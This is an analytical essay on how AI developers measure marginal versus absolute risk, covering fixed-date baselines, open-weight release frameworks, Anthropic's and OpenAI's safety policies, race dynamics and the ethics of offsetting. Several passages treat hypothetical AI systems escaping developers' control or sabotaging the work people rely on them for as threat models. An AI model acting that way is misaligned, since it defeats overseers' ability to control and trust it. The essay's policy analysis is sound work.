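| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 10% | 159% | 61% |

A regulator who acts once risk has risen by 20% would step in at the second release if they measured from the original baseline, but never if they compared each release only with existing tools. If the threshold were a doubling of risk, they would step in at the eighth release under the original baseline, but never under one updated after the fifth release, because neither set of five releases doubles the risk by itself.

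The Clean Air Act has a similar gap, since an owner can carry out separate projects that each add 39 tons. But the owner can also bring emissions back down by closing a boiler. A published model stays available, so a mistaken release becomes part of the baseline against which the next release looks harmless.

### What developers of open models propose in 2026

The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models, and report that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. But they warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and tell developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold.

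In this scheme, a developer classes a model as green, yellow or red. It may publish the weights of a green model in full. It should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, for instance to vetted researchers first. It suspends the release of a red model, which has crossed a threshold such as a specified level of help with biological weapons. The developer must judge the model by what a well-resourced team could make it do after fine-tuning, so an open model crosses the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

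One part of the framework still has a moving baseline, because models well below the closed frontier need only lighter evaluation and that frontier keeps rising. If open models always trail the best closed models by a year, they could qualify for lighter evaluation every year while becoming far more dangerous than the models that first qualified. The red lines limit this problem because they describe outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do. However, their effectiveness depends on the quality of the tests for them, and the framework is guidance that a developer with an interest in releasing its models helped write.

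### Baselines with a date

A developer can keep the baseline fixed by tying it to a specific year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. That was before ChatGPT, so help from later chatbots does not count as part of the baseline. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches this threshold.

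Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel weapons that could cause a catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. As an example of "otherwise", a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's, because the 2023 baseline is only an example and the separate threshold for known weapons has no date.

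OpenAI and Anthropic both use earlier progress as a baseline for judging AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI measures against 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress, compared partly with the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. Comparing each year only with the one before could miss a gradual speedup. If progress sped up by 30% a year, the rate would more than double in three years without doubling in any single year.

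A baseline with a fixed date becomes harder to use as time passes. To test a model against the tools of 2021, researchers would have to give the comparison group a version of the internet with nothing published since then, and recruit novices who had learned nothing from chatbots. The trial of AI help for novices described in the last section avoided this problem by using the internet as it was at the time. A company that promises a comparison with 2021 will have to rely increasingly on experts' guesses about what people could have done then.

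The threshold also stops distinguishing between new models, because eventually even a mediocre one may help novices more than the tools of 2021 did. If better models are already free to download, safeguards on the mediocre model would inconvenience its users and stop few attackers. A company might respond by moving the baseline date forward, but that would hide the accumulated rise in risk, as in the last column of the table. It would be better to keep the old date to measure how far the danger has grown, and add a comparison with current tools to estimate how much of that danger a restriction on this model could remove.

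Defences change too. If DNA suppliers now check their customers, the same advice may lead to fewer attacks than it would have in 2021. Tse and colleagues allow for this by treating society's resilience as part of the threshold. A baseline that fixes attackers' tools at an old date should still use present-day defences, or it will overstate some risks and miss others where defences have weakened.

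### Meta's test of uniqueness

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework instead reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic threat. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped inform its own criteria, one of which is that a harm must be "net new", meaning it would not be possible at that scale, by that attacker or for that cost with existing tools. But OpenAI excludes frontier AI from those tools and gives 2021 as an example of the date used to define them. Meta's test has no such date, so the alternatives against which a model is compared can grow over time.

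The test is useful when a model is the only thing that makes an attack possible, because withholding the model then prevents the attack. It is unreliable when more than one model would make the attack possible. Suppose two companies each publish a model that would let a small group create a dangerous pathogen. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the group could use the other one, yet the attack would be impossible if both companies had withheld their models. If one company publishes first, its model uniquely enables the attack until the second is published, and the second never does.

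A series of releases can also pass a test of added risk if each model is only slightly more helpful to attackers than its predecessor, and it may then be hard to identify the one that made an attack possible. Closed models complicate the test further, since a closed model that reliably refuses to help an attacker is not a real alternative for that attacker. Meta told NTIA that analysts should compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones, which is reasonable only if they compare what attackers can actually obtain from each.

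### When there is no earlier risk to subtract

All of these comparisons assume that people could attempt the harm without the new model. Criminals, for example, attacked computers long before language models existed. In a method for estimating AI risk published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues first use past incidents to estimate the risk when attackers make no real use of language models. They then ask experts how much AI would add. They note in passing that this works differently for loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, because no "baseline" exists. No AI system could escape human control before capable AI systems existed.

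Against the no-AI baseline, the marginal risk of losing control is therefore the same as the *absolute risk*, the whole risk with nothing subtracted. A developer can claim a smaller figure only by comparing its system with other AI systems, and even then the figure may not be much smaller. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping control. The total risk is 9.6%, of which the tenth system adds 0.91 percentage points, nearly as much as the first. By contrast, a tenth model that duplicates the others may add almost no misuse risk, because attackers already have what they need. If the ten systems shared the same faults, the tenth would also add less risk of escape, but a developer would have to show that they did.

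Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open release because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Under NTIA's first condition, this would be a good reason to leave it out. But the risk could still be large, and the framework keeps loss of control among the red lines that can stop a release. Open release may also add to the risk, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model that begins to behave dangerously, whereas people running copies of an open model may never install the repair.

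### The gap between attackers and defenders

Marginal risk also depends on who gets a model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The developer of a new AI model decides whether to give it to both sides at once, to the defender early, or to neither.

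| Models available | Defender's losses | Frequency of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have GPT-4o | 13.79 | 0.27 |
| Both sides have Claude Mythos Preview | 13.22 | 0.34 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.47 | 0.26 |

Landolt and colleagues find that giving both cyberattackers and defenders a much better model hardly changes the defenders' losses but makes attacks more frequent, because attackers have fewer steps to complete. Giving defenders the model first cuts their losses by more than a quarter, and this is the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations. For Mythos Preview, their main calculation gives defenders a lead of 24 weeks.

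The exact figures deserve little weight because Landolt and colleagues took the success rates for each step from five simulated experts, all run on one language model, and chose the cost of delay themselves. They also leave out competition between developers, and the lead disappears if attackers obtain the new model some other way. The general point is more reliable because it follows from defenders having more tasks than attackers, though it would fail where defenders could act faster.

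An open model that only matches the abilities of an existing closed one can still add risk if the closed model's developer has been giving it only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Publishing the open model's weights permanently gives everyone else access to equivalent abilities. A developer that intends to publish can give some defenders early access. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then opened broader access and published the full weights last. Many small organisations will not be chosen as partners, however, and open weights may be their only way to get a strong defensive tool.

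### Many small contributions

Marginal analysis protects developers and users from restrictions that would achieve little. In the example of ten releases, blocking the tenth would reduce the yearly chance of an attack by at most 0.24 percentage points. An official who claimed the full 2.6 points for the ban would be blaming one model for risk that search engines and earlier models had already created. The public would lose the model's benefits for a much smaller gain in safety than the official had claimed.

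But if ten different companies had made those releases, each could truthfully say that it had added less than a quarter of a point, even though together they would have added 1.6 points. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, see a similar danger in company policies that measure risk relative to competitors, which they say could collectively weaken standards over time. One company's restraint would achieve little, which is a good argument against restricting that company alone. But restraint by all ten would have prevented the whole increase, so this is a poor argument against a rule that covers them all.

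Under American air pollution law, regulators consider how much pollution a plant's project would add, but they demand more of the owner where the air is already too dirty. A comparable rule for open models would become stricter as total risk rose, so the tenth release would face a harder test than the first even if each added the same proportion. Someone would have to estimate the total risk, which developers don't provide when they report only the marginal risk of their own models.

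## Company safety policies that take rivals as given

Anthropic's safety policy now requires it to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk, but also gives it more freedom to go ahead when total risk is high. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level. The third version, which took effect in February 2026 and which Anthropic has revised four times since, lets the company defend a decision partly by pointing to the danger from its competitors. OpenAI has had a narrower provision of this kind since April 2025.

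### The earlier promise and its footnote

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and listed the safeguards each required. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and it would not train an equally capable model until its security was good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original 2023 policy similarly, as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

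This resembles an added-risk test, because the company's duty depended on its own models. The test was less strict than it sounds, because Anthropic never put a number on "acceptable" and had not yet written the safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic had also left itself an exception based on what rivals do. In a footnote, it considered the case where another developer passed one of the thresholds, or came close, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk, it might lower the safeguards it required of itself. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

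Anthropic writes in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that its previous policy applied "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. That is true of the previous policy's main text but not of its footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, is more accurate in *responsible scaling policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving his own views. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself. His defence answers the charge that the change came without warning, but the old policy's exception required a reckless rival, and the new policy has no such requirement.

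### Why Anthropic changed the policy

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had not shown clearly whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had prioritized competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had envisaged for more dangerous models. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

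These are reasons to doubt that Anthropic could keep both its promise and its place among the leading developers. They don't show that it should break the promise, since the old policy already said what to do when safeguards were missing. Anthropic considered defining the higher standards to be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose.

In the introduction to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic argues against simply stopping. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went on without them, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe. Anthropic concludes that the risk that matters to society is the risk from all developers together.

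The policy therefore has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI systems that might sabotage the work people rely on them for, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that such sabotage will not substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to report on its systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry but does not guarantee that it will. For AI that dramatically speeds up research, Anthropic says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

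Anthropic thus recommends an absolute standard for everyone but will not promise to meet it alone. This is no more inconsistent than voting for a higher tax without voluntarily paying extra. But people will reasonably doubt the voter's sincerity if he never campaigns for the tax, and Anthropic's policy does require it to account for its advocacy for the standard in some circumstances.

### How the marginal-risk procedure works

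Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' AI.

A footnote defines *marginal risk analysis* as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This definition doesn't specify a calculation. A company could mean that total risk would barely fall if it stopped developing AI, or that it is responsible for only a small share of the total. These amounts can differ greatly. If three similar companies supply tools to the same attackers, each accounts for a third of the attacks, but removing one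 company might prevent almost none.

Further duties apply if Anthropic judges that the absolute risk from the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The report must then also cover:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its models or advancing the frontier
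- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. The four disclosures are required if the marginal risk argument plays any part at all. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to apply the policy, so one of the two people who normally approve a report would also decide whether the Board and the Trust must approve it.

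The company may not have needed this procedure yet. In July 2026 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer's pause leaves the world less safe, had not arisen. A company also has no need to compare itself with competitors if it can show that its absolute risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, none of them about competitors. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

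### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
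| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one has no strong safety argument | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

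The last row follows from what the other commitments leave out. The situation it describes is probably the most dangerous of the four, and a single careless competitor is enough to cause it.

The standards of evidence also favour going ahead. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it leads or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases it has made no promise to delay. A more cautious rule would require a delay unless there was clear evidence that a careless rival was close behind. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a company with no safety policy has the same freedom.

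On 2 November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automating research. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article credited jointly to a bot, explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic may therefore not yet have a highly capable model, but its promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers one that it will "imminently develop". Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

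A baseline also affects when a model counts as highly capable. Under the doubling test described in the last section, progress must be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI and the rate Anthropic would now expect without it. Suppose progress once ran at 100 units a year and would now have slowed to 40, but AI keeps it at 100. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, yet Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this would not cross the threshold. It reasons that steady progress is likely to stay steady instead of accelerating. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect a runaway process. But the historical comparison hides AI's contribution to the pace, as a similar comparison hid the effect of fuel standards on the weight of cars.

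### OpenAI's narrower exception

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns a rival that develops or releases a system at one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk of severe harm whatever OpenAI did, and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area on three conditions:

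- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim

| | Anthropic's 2025 footnote | OpenAI's section 4.3 | Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What has to happen first** | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI confirms it | Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high |
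| **Limit on the company** | None stated, beyond its own added risk being small | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards stronger than the rival's | None stated |
| **What it tells the public** | The overall risk, including its own | That it has changed its safeguards, and why they are still stronger | Its absolute risk and the four disclosures |

OpenAI's exception is harder to use, while Anthropic has to explain itself more fully. Combining the two approaches would be better than either alone, because full disclosure does not stop a company from going ahead, and a limit is hard to enforce if outsiders cannot see the total risk.

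Like other comparisons with rivals, this exception makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control, because one company's system can escape whether or not another company's has. Even for misuse, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 60% and still be more protective than the rival. Any other company with the same rule could then do the same. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company could argue that its own change made no meaningful difference.

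The conditions require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge any use of the exception. In August 2026 the company said it would rewrite its safety rules, so section 4.3 may be changed or removed.

### Three firms that each add one point

Suppose three identical firms can each build advanced AI. The risk of extinction from AI is 6% if one of them builds it, 8% if two do and 9% if all three do. Each firm can truthfully say that it adds only 1 percentage point to the risk from the other two. Their three claims add up to 3 points, but together the firms have created a risk of 9%.

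| Firms that stop | Remaining risk from AI | Reduction from the last firm to stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | |
| One | 8% | 1 point |
| Two | 6% | 2 points |
| All three | 0% | 6 points |

Each firm that stops reduces the risk by more than the one before it, so an agreement that leaves out one firm gives up two-thirds of the possible reduction. If responsibility for the 9% were divided equally, each firm would answer for 3 percentage points, three times the marginal risk it would report.

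A firm that uses the rival baseline for its risks should also use it for its benefits. In the first section's example, AI cuts background risk from 3% to 1% no matter who builds it, and total risk is 8.92% with two firms and 9.91% with three. The third firm raises the total by about a percentage point and gets no credit for the fall in background risk, because its rivals would have brought that about without it. To pass, it has to do something its rivals would not. Anthropic's policy calls for a description of the benefits of "advancing frontier capabilities" but doesn't specify a baseline. If the company subtracted the risks its rivals would create but counted benefits they would also provide, it would be using different baselines for risks and benefits.

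Whether the firms can escape this situation depends on how much they want to build. Suppose each firm's leaders think taking part is worth up to 1.5 points of extra risk. The third firm will join if the other two are building, because it adds only 1 point, but no firm will start alone, because the first would add 6. Either situation can last, and all three firms prefer that nobody builds. Each firm will stay out if it is confident that the others will too, so promises like those in Anthropic's appendix could work if competitors could verify them.

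Now suppose taking part is worth 7 points to each firm. Each will build regardless of what the others do, because even the first firm to build adds only 6 points of risk. They would all be better off if nobody built, because the total risk of 9 points is more than the 7 that each gains. But if they agreed not to build, a firm that trusted the others to keep the agreement would gain by breaking it, so someone would have to enforce it. Anthropic says that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

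### Which risks are unavoidable

Anthropic's definition of marginal risk covers only the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. In the three-firm example, the 8% from the other two firms is a fixed background only if the third firm cannot affect it.

Anthropic's own account suggests that one company's safety policy can influence its rivals. Its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies have since added filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. GovAI writes that such frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its responsible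 practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

If rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, they may also copy its speed. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too. The third firm's true contribution depends on which effect is larger.

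| What the other two firms do if the third stops | Risk without the third firm | What the third firm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on exactly as now | 8% | 1 point |
| Slow down and take more care | 5% | 4 points |
| Speed up, or drop safeguards they had copied | 10% | Minus 1 point |

Only the first row treats the rivals' risk as fixed. A company that counts its good influence on rivals but not its effect on the race will report a figure that is too low, and a company that does the opposite will report one that is too high.

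A risk that one company cannot avoid may be avoidable if several act together. Each of the three firms might keep building because it correctly expects the other two to do so, even though the risk would fall to zero if all three stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the chief executive rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster (Amodei, 2026). He says the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He is right, but the risks from his competitors' systems depend on such choices too.

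Anthropic's duty to describe its efforts to encourage regulation partly deals with this, since the description would help show whether the company tried to avoid the risk it calls unavoidable. It would also help to require Anthropic to estimate how competitors' speed and safeguards would change if it slowed down.

### If a less careful rival would build it anyway

Developers often argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would build the same thing anyway. This shows only that stopping achieves less than it seems to, not that it would do harm. In the three-firm example, if one firm stops and the other two carry on as before, total AI risk still falls from 9% to 8%.

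The third firm's departure would raise the total only if the risk from the other two rose above 9%, an increase of more than an eighth. That could happen if they took over its customers, staff and computer chips and used them less carefully, or if a fourth firm with worse safeguards took its place. Governments might also have nobody left to show them that strict safeguards are practical, and a careful firm could lose access to the most advanced models, which some safety research requires. These are serious reasons, but each is a prediction about what rivals would do differently, and the fact that they would continue is not enough to support it.

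Anthropic applies its argument against pausing on its own to both short delays and leaving the field, but the argument is weaker against short delays. A firm that stops for two months to fix a dangerous fault is unlikely to lose its staff or its influence, whereas one that leaves permanently would probably lose both.

It also matters how far ahead a company must be to have any influence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, has criticised Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei himself admits a company can still raise the industry's standards from second or joint-first place. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat and keep most of the influence that is supposed to justify its speed.

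Calvin also charges that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. This is mostly right, though version 3 still promises to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead. That promise does not require any competitor to act first, but it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms with a list of sacrifices, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological requests very strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, but thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them.

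The list is some evidence that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, as its argument requires. But the list can't replace a commitment, which matters most when a company would rather not slow down.

### Who checks the forecast

All three firms in the example might sincerely believe that they are the most careful, but at least two of them must be wrong. Anyone who hears a company make this claim, and knows nothing else about the company, should therefore be sceptical.

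Companies also have a financial reason to believe it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus, reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* puts each of the seven co-founders' stakes at more than $20 billion, and the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, worries that being a public company will increase the pressure to stay ahead. These incentives are a good reason for someone outside Anthropic to check its forecasts about rivals, though they don't show that the forecasts are wrong.

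The Board and the Trust provide one check. NPR reports that the Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three. The Trust could therefore resist a chief executive who relied on a weak argument about competitors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they agree unanimously and win a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over a safety decision, the founders and employees could join forces and neutralise the Trust's rights.

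External review is another possible check. Anthropic requires one if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for one. Relying on marginal risk does not trigger a review by itself, so a report could rest mainly on claims about competitors and still not require external review.

Zinner describes how METR, an outside reviewer, read the August report's unredacted section on AI research and concluded that the public version understated how much progress had accelerated. METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, just below the doubling that defines the threshold. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.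 Anthropic also withheld some material, including forecasts for future models, and said its redactions were meant to keep other developers from getting information that could speed them up. Competition is therefore part of Anthropic's reason both for going ahead and for not publishing the evidence.

Some critics reject the race altogether. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article written by an AI, reports that Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute, which he chairs, have condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can build itself. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wants the company to lobby governments and work with its competitors for a complete ban on such systems. IBTimes UK also reports that he thinks Anthropic is among the few organisations that might build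 one by 2027. The fewer such organisations there are, the harder it is to call the risk unavoidable, because in the three-firm example the last two firms to stop remove 8 of the 9 points.

Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe, and it discusses policy changes that would keep humans in control. This addresses the fear of unsupervised AI but not the objection that the race itself is dangerous. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Coxon also wants the companies to act together, so much of the disagreement is about what Anthropic should do until the companies agree.

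## Whether a developer's safety work can offset the risk it adds

AI developers also defend their work by saying that they make other companies' systems safer. If a company's research, example and lobbying remove more risk from its rivals' AI than its own AI adds, the company lowers total risk by taking part. This argument relies on *offsetting*, which means reducing risk by one act to make up for imposing risk by another. Philosophers have discussed offsetting mostly for carbon emissions and eating meat, and they disagree about whether it can make a harmful act permissible.

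### The case for building AI in order to make it safer

In its current safety policy, Anthropic says it aims for its models to do the world more good than harm. It hopes to move the industry towards stronger safeguards by setting an example, solving open technical problems and lobbying governments and industry groups. When it relies on marginal risk, the benefits it must describe include its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. But the policy does not require it to estimate how much this work lowers the risk from other companies' systems, so Anthropic could comply without showing that it removes more risk than it adds.

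In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that the good Anthropic can do probably outweighs its part in speeding up the AI race and building risky systems. He thinks some valuable actions are easier for a leading AI company than for anyone else, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to take them. His examples include publishing alignment research on the most advanced models, demonstrating dangerous model behaviour, and supporting the right regulations and pauses. Carlsmith wrote the essay when he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and he speaks only for himself.

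Carlsmith says the industry seems worse when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that concentrating so many safety researchers in one company may do harm. He is also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business.

He has much larger reservations about the project as a whole. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic itself could cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else might build it anyway.

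Anthropic adds a great deal of risk compared with a world where governments stop every developer, but Carlsmith thinks it probably removes some compared with a world where its rivals carry on without it. The two halves of his essay use these different baselines, so they are consistent, although one commenter wrote that the essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

### Preventing a harm and making up for one

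*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (John, Askell and Wilkinson) distinguishes four kinds of offsetting, using the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot. The last column of the table below adds a developer's equivalent for each.

| Kind of offsetting | What Hiroki does next | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention | Catches the brick before it lands | Corrects a dangerous fault in its model before release |
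| Compensation | Pays Gemma's hospital bills | Pays the victims of a cyberattack that its model made possible |
| Similar help for other people | Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Helps a rival prevent cyberattacks on other people |
| Different help for other people | Gives to a children's charity | Pays for malaria treatment |

If Hiroki catches the brick before it hits Gemma, she has nothing to complain about. If it hits her and he pays her bills, he has still injured her, though not paying would be worse. If he helps other people instead, Gemma still has a broken foot and no compensation.

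John Broome argued in his 2012 book *Climate Matters* that people who successfully offset all their carbon emissions do no harm by emitting, which would make carbon offsetting a case of harm prevention. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the idea that offsetting is as good as not emitting. According to the paper, that idea would let an average American pay $210 a year to go on emitting, without guilt, more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over three times the global average.

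John and colleagues reject it because the weather is chaotic. They quote a later article in which Broome himself points out that a Sunday drive will eventually cause typhoons to form at different times and places, so that different people die. A flight over the Atlantic in May and trees planted in the Congo Basin in June change the weather in different ways. The trees may save as many people as the flight kills, but they will be different people. John and colleagues therefore compare the passenger to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths.

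Barry and Cullity (2021) asked when a risky act and a risk-reducing act together leave nobody with a complaint. In a later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they imagine a lottery in which everyone has a numbered ball in a bag and the person whose ball is drawn will suffer harm. Somebody shakes the bag just before the draw. This will probably change who suffers, but it makes nobody more likely to suffer, so it imposes no risk. They argue that emitting carbon and removing the same amount from the air can be like shaking the bag, if the removal is large enough and comes at the right time.

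In one thought experiment, Meg and Greg each poison a river with a motorboat. Meg runs a machine that removes as much poison from the same river as her boat adds, so the people downstream are in no more danger than before. Greg runs his machine in a different river from the one he pollutes, which makes one town safer and another less safe. He has to justify himself to the town he endangers, and the benefit to the other town does not seem to help him do so.

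John and colleagues reply with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, without knowing who will pick it up. Each civilian's chance of death returns to what it was before she fired, yet she has plainly done wrong. The case shows that restoring everyone's chances cannot excuse every act. But her victims can also complain that she meant to kill, whereas someone who takes a flight has no such intention. Barry and Cullity claim only that offsetting can answer the charge of recklessness or negligence, and they allow that other objections may remain.

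### An offset against extinction

Suppose a firm's AI adds 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, while its safety research cuts the risk from its rivals' systems by 1.5 points. If the rivals would otherwise pose a risk of 8%, as in the three-firm example, total risk falls to 7.5%, and every living person's chance of surviving AI rises from 92% to 92.5%.

The weather objection does not apply here, because extinction kills everyone. The firm's system might kill people who would otherwise have lived, or its research might save people who would otherwise have died, but no possible future contains both a group that the firm killed and another that it saved from extinction. Carbon offsetting can lead to a future in which it has killed some people and saved others, even if it leaves everyone's chances unchanged.

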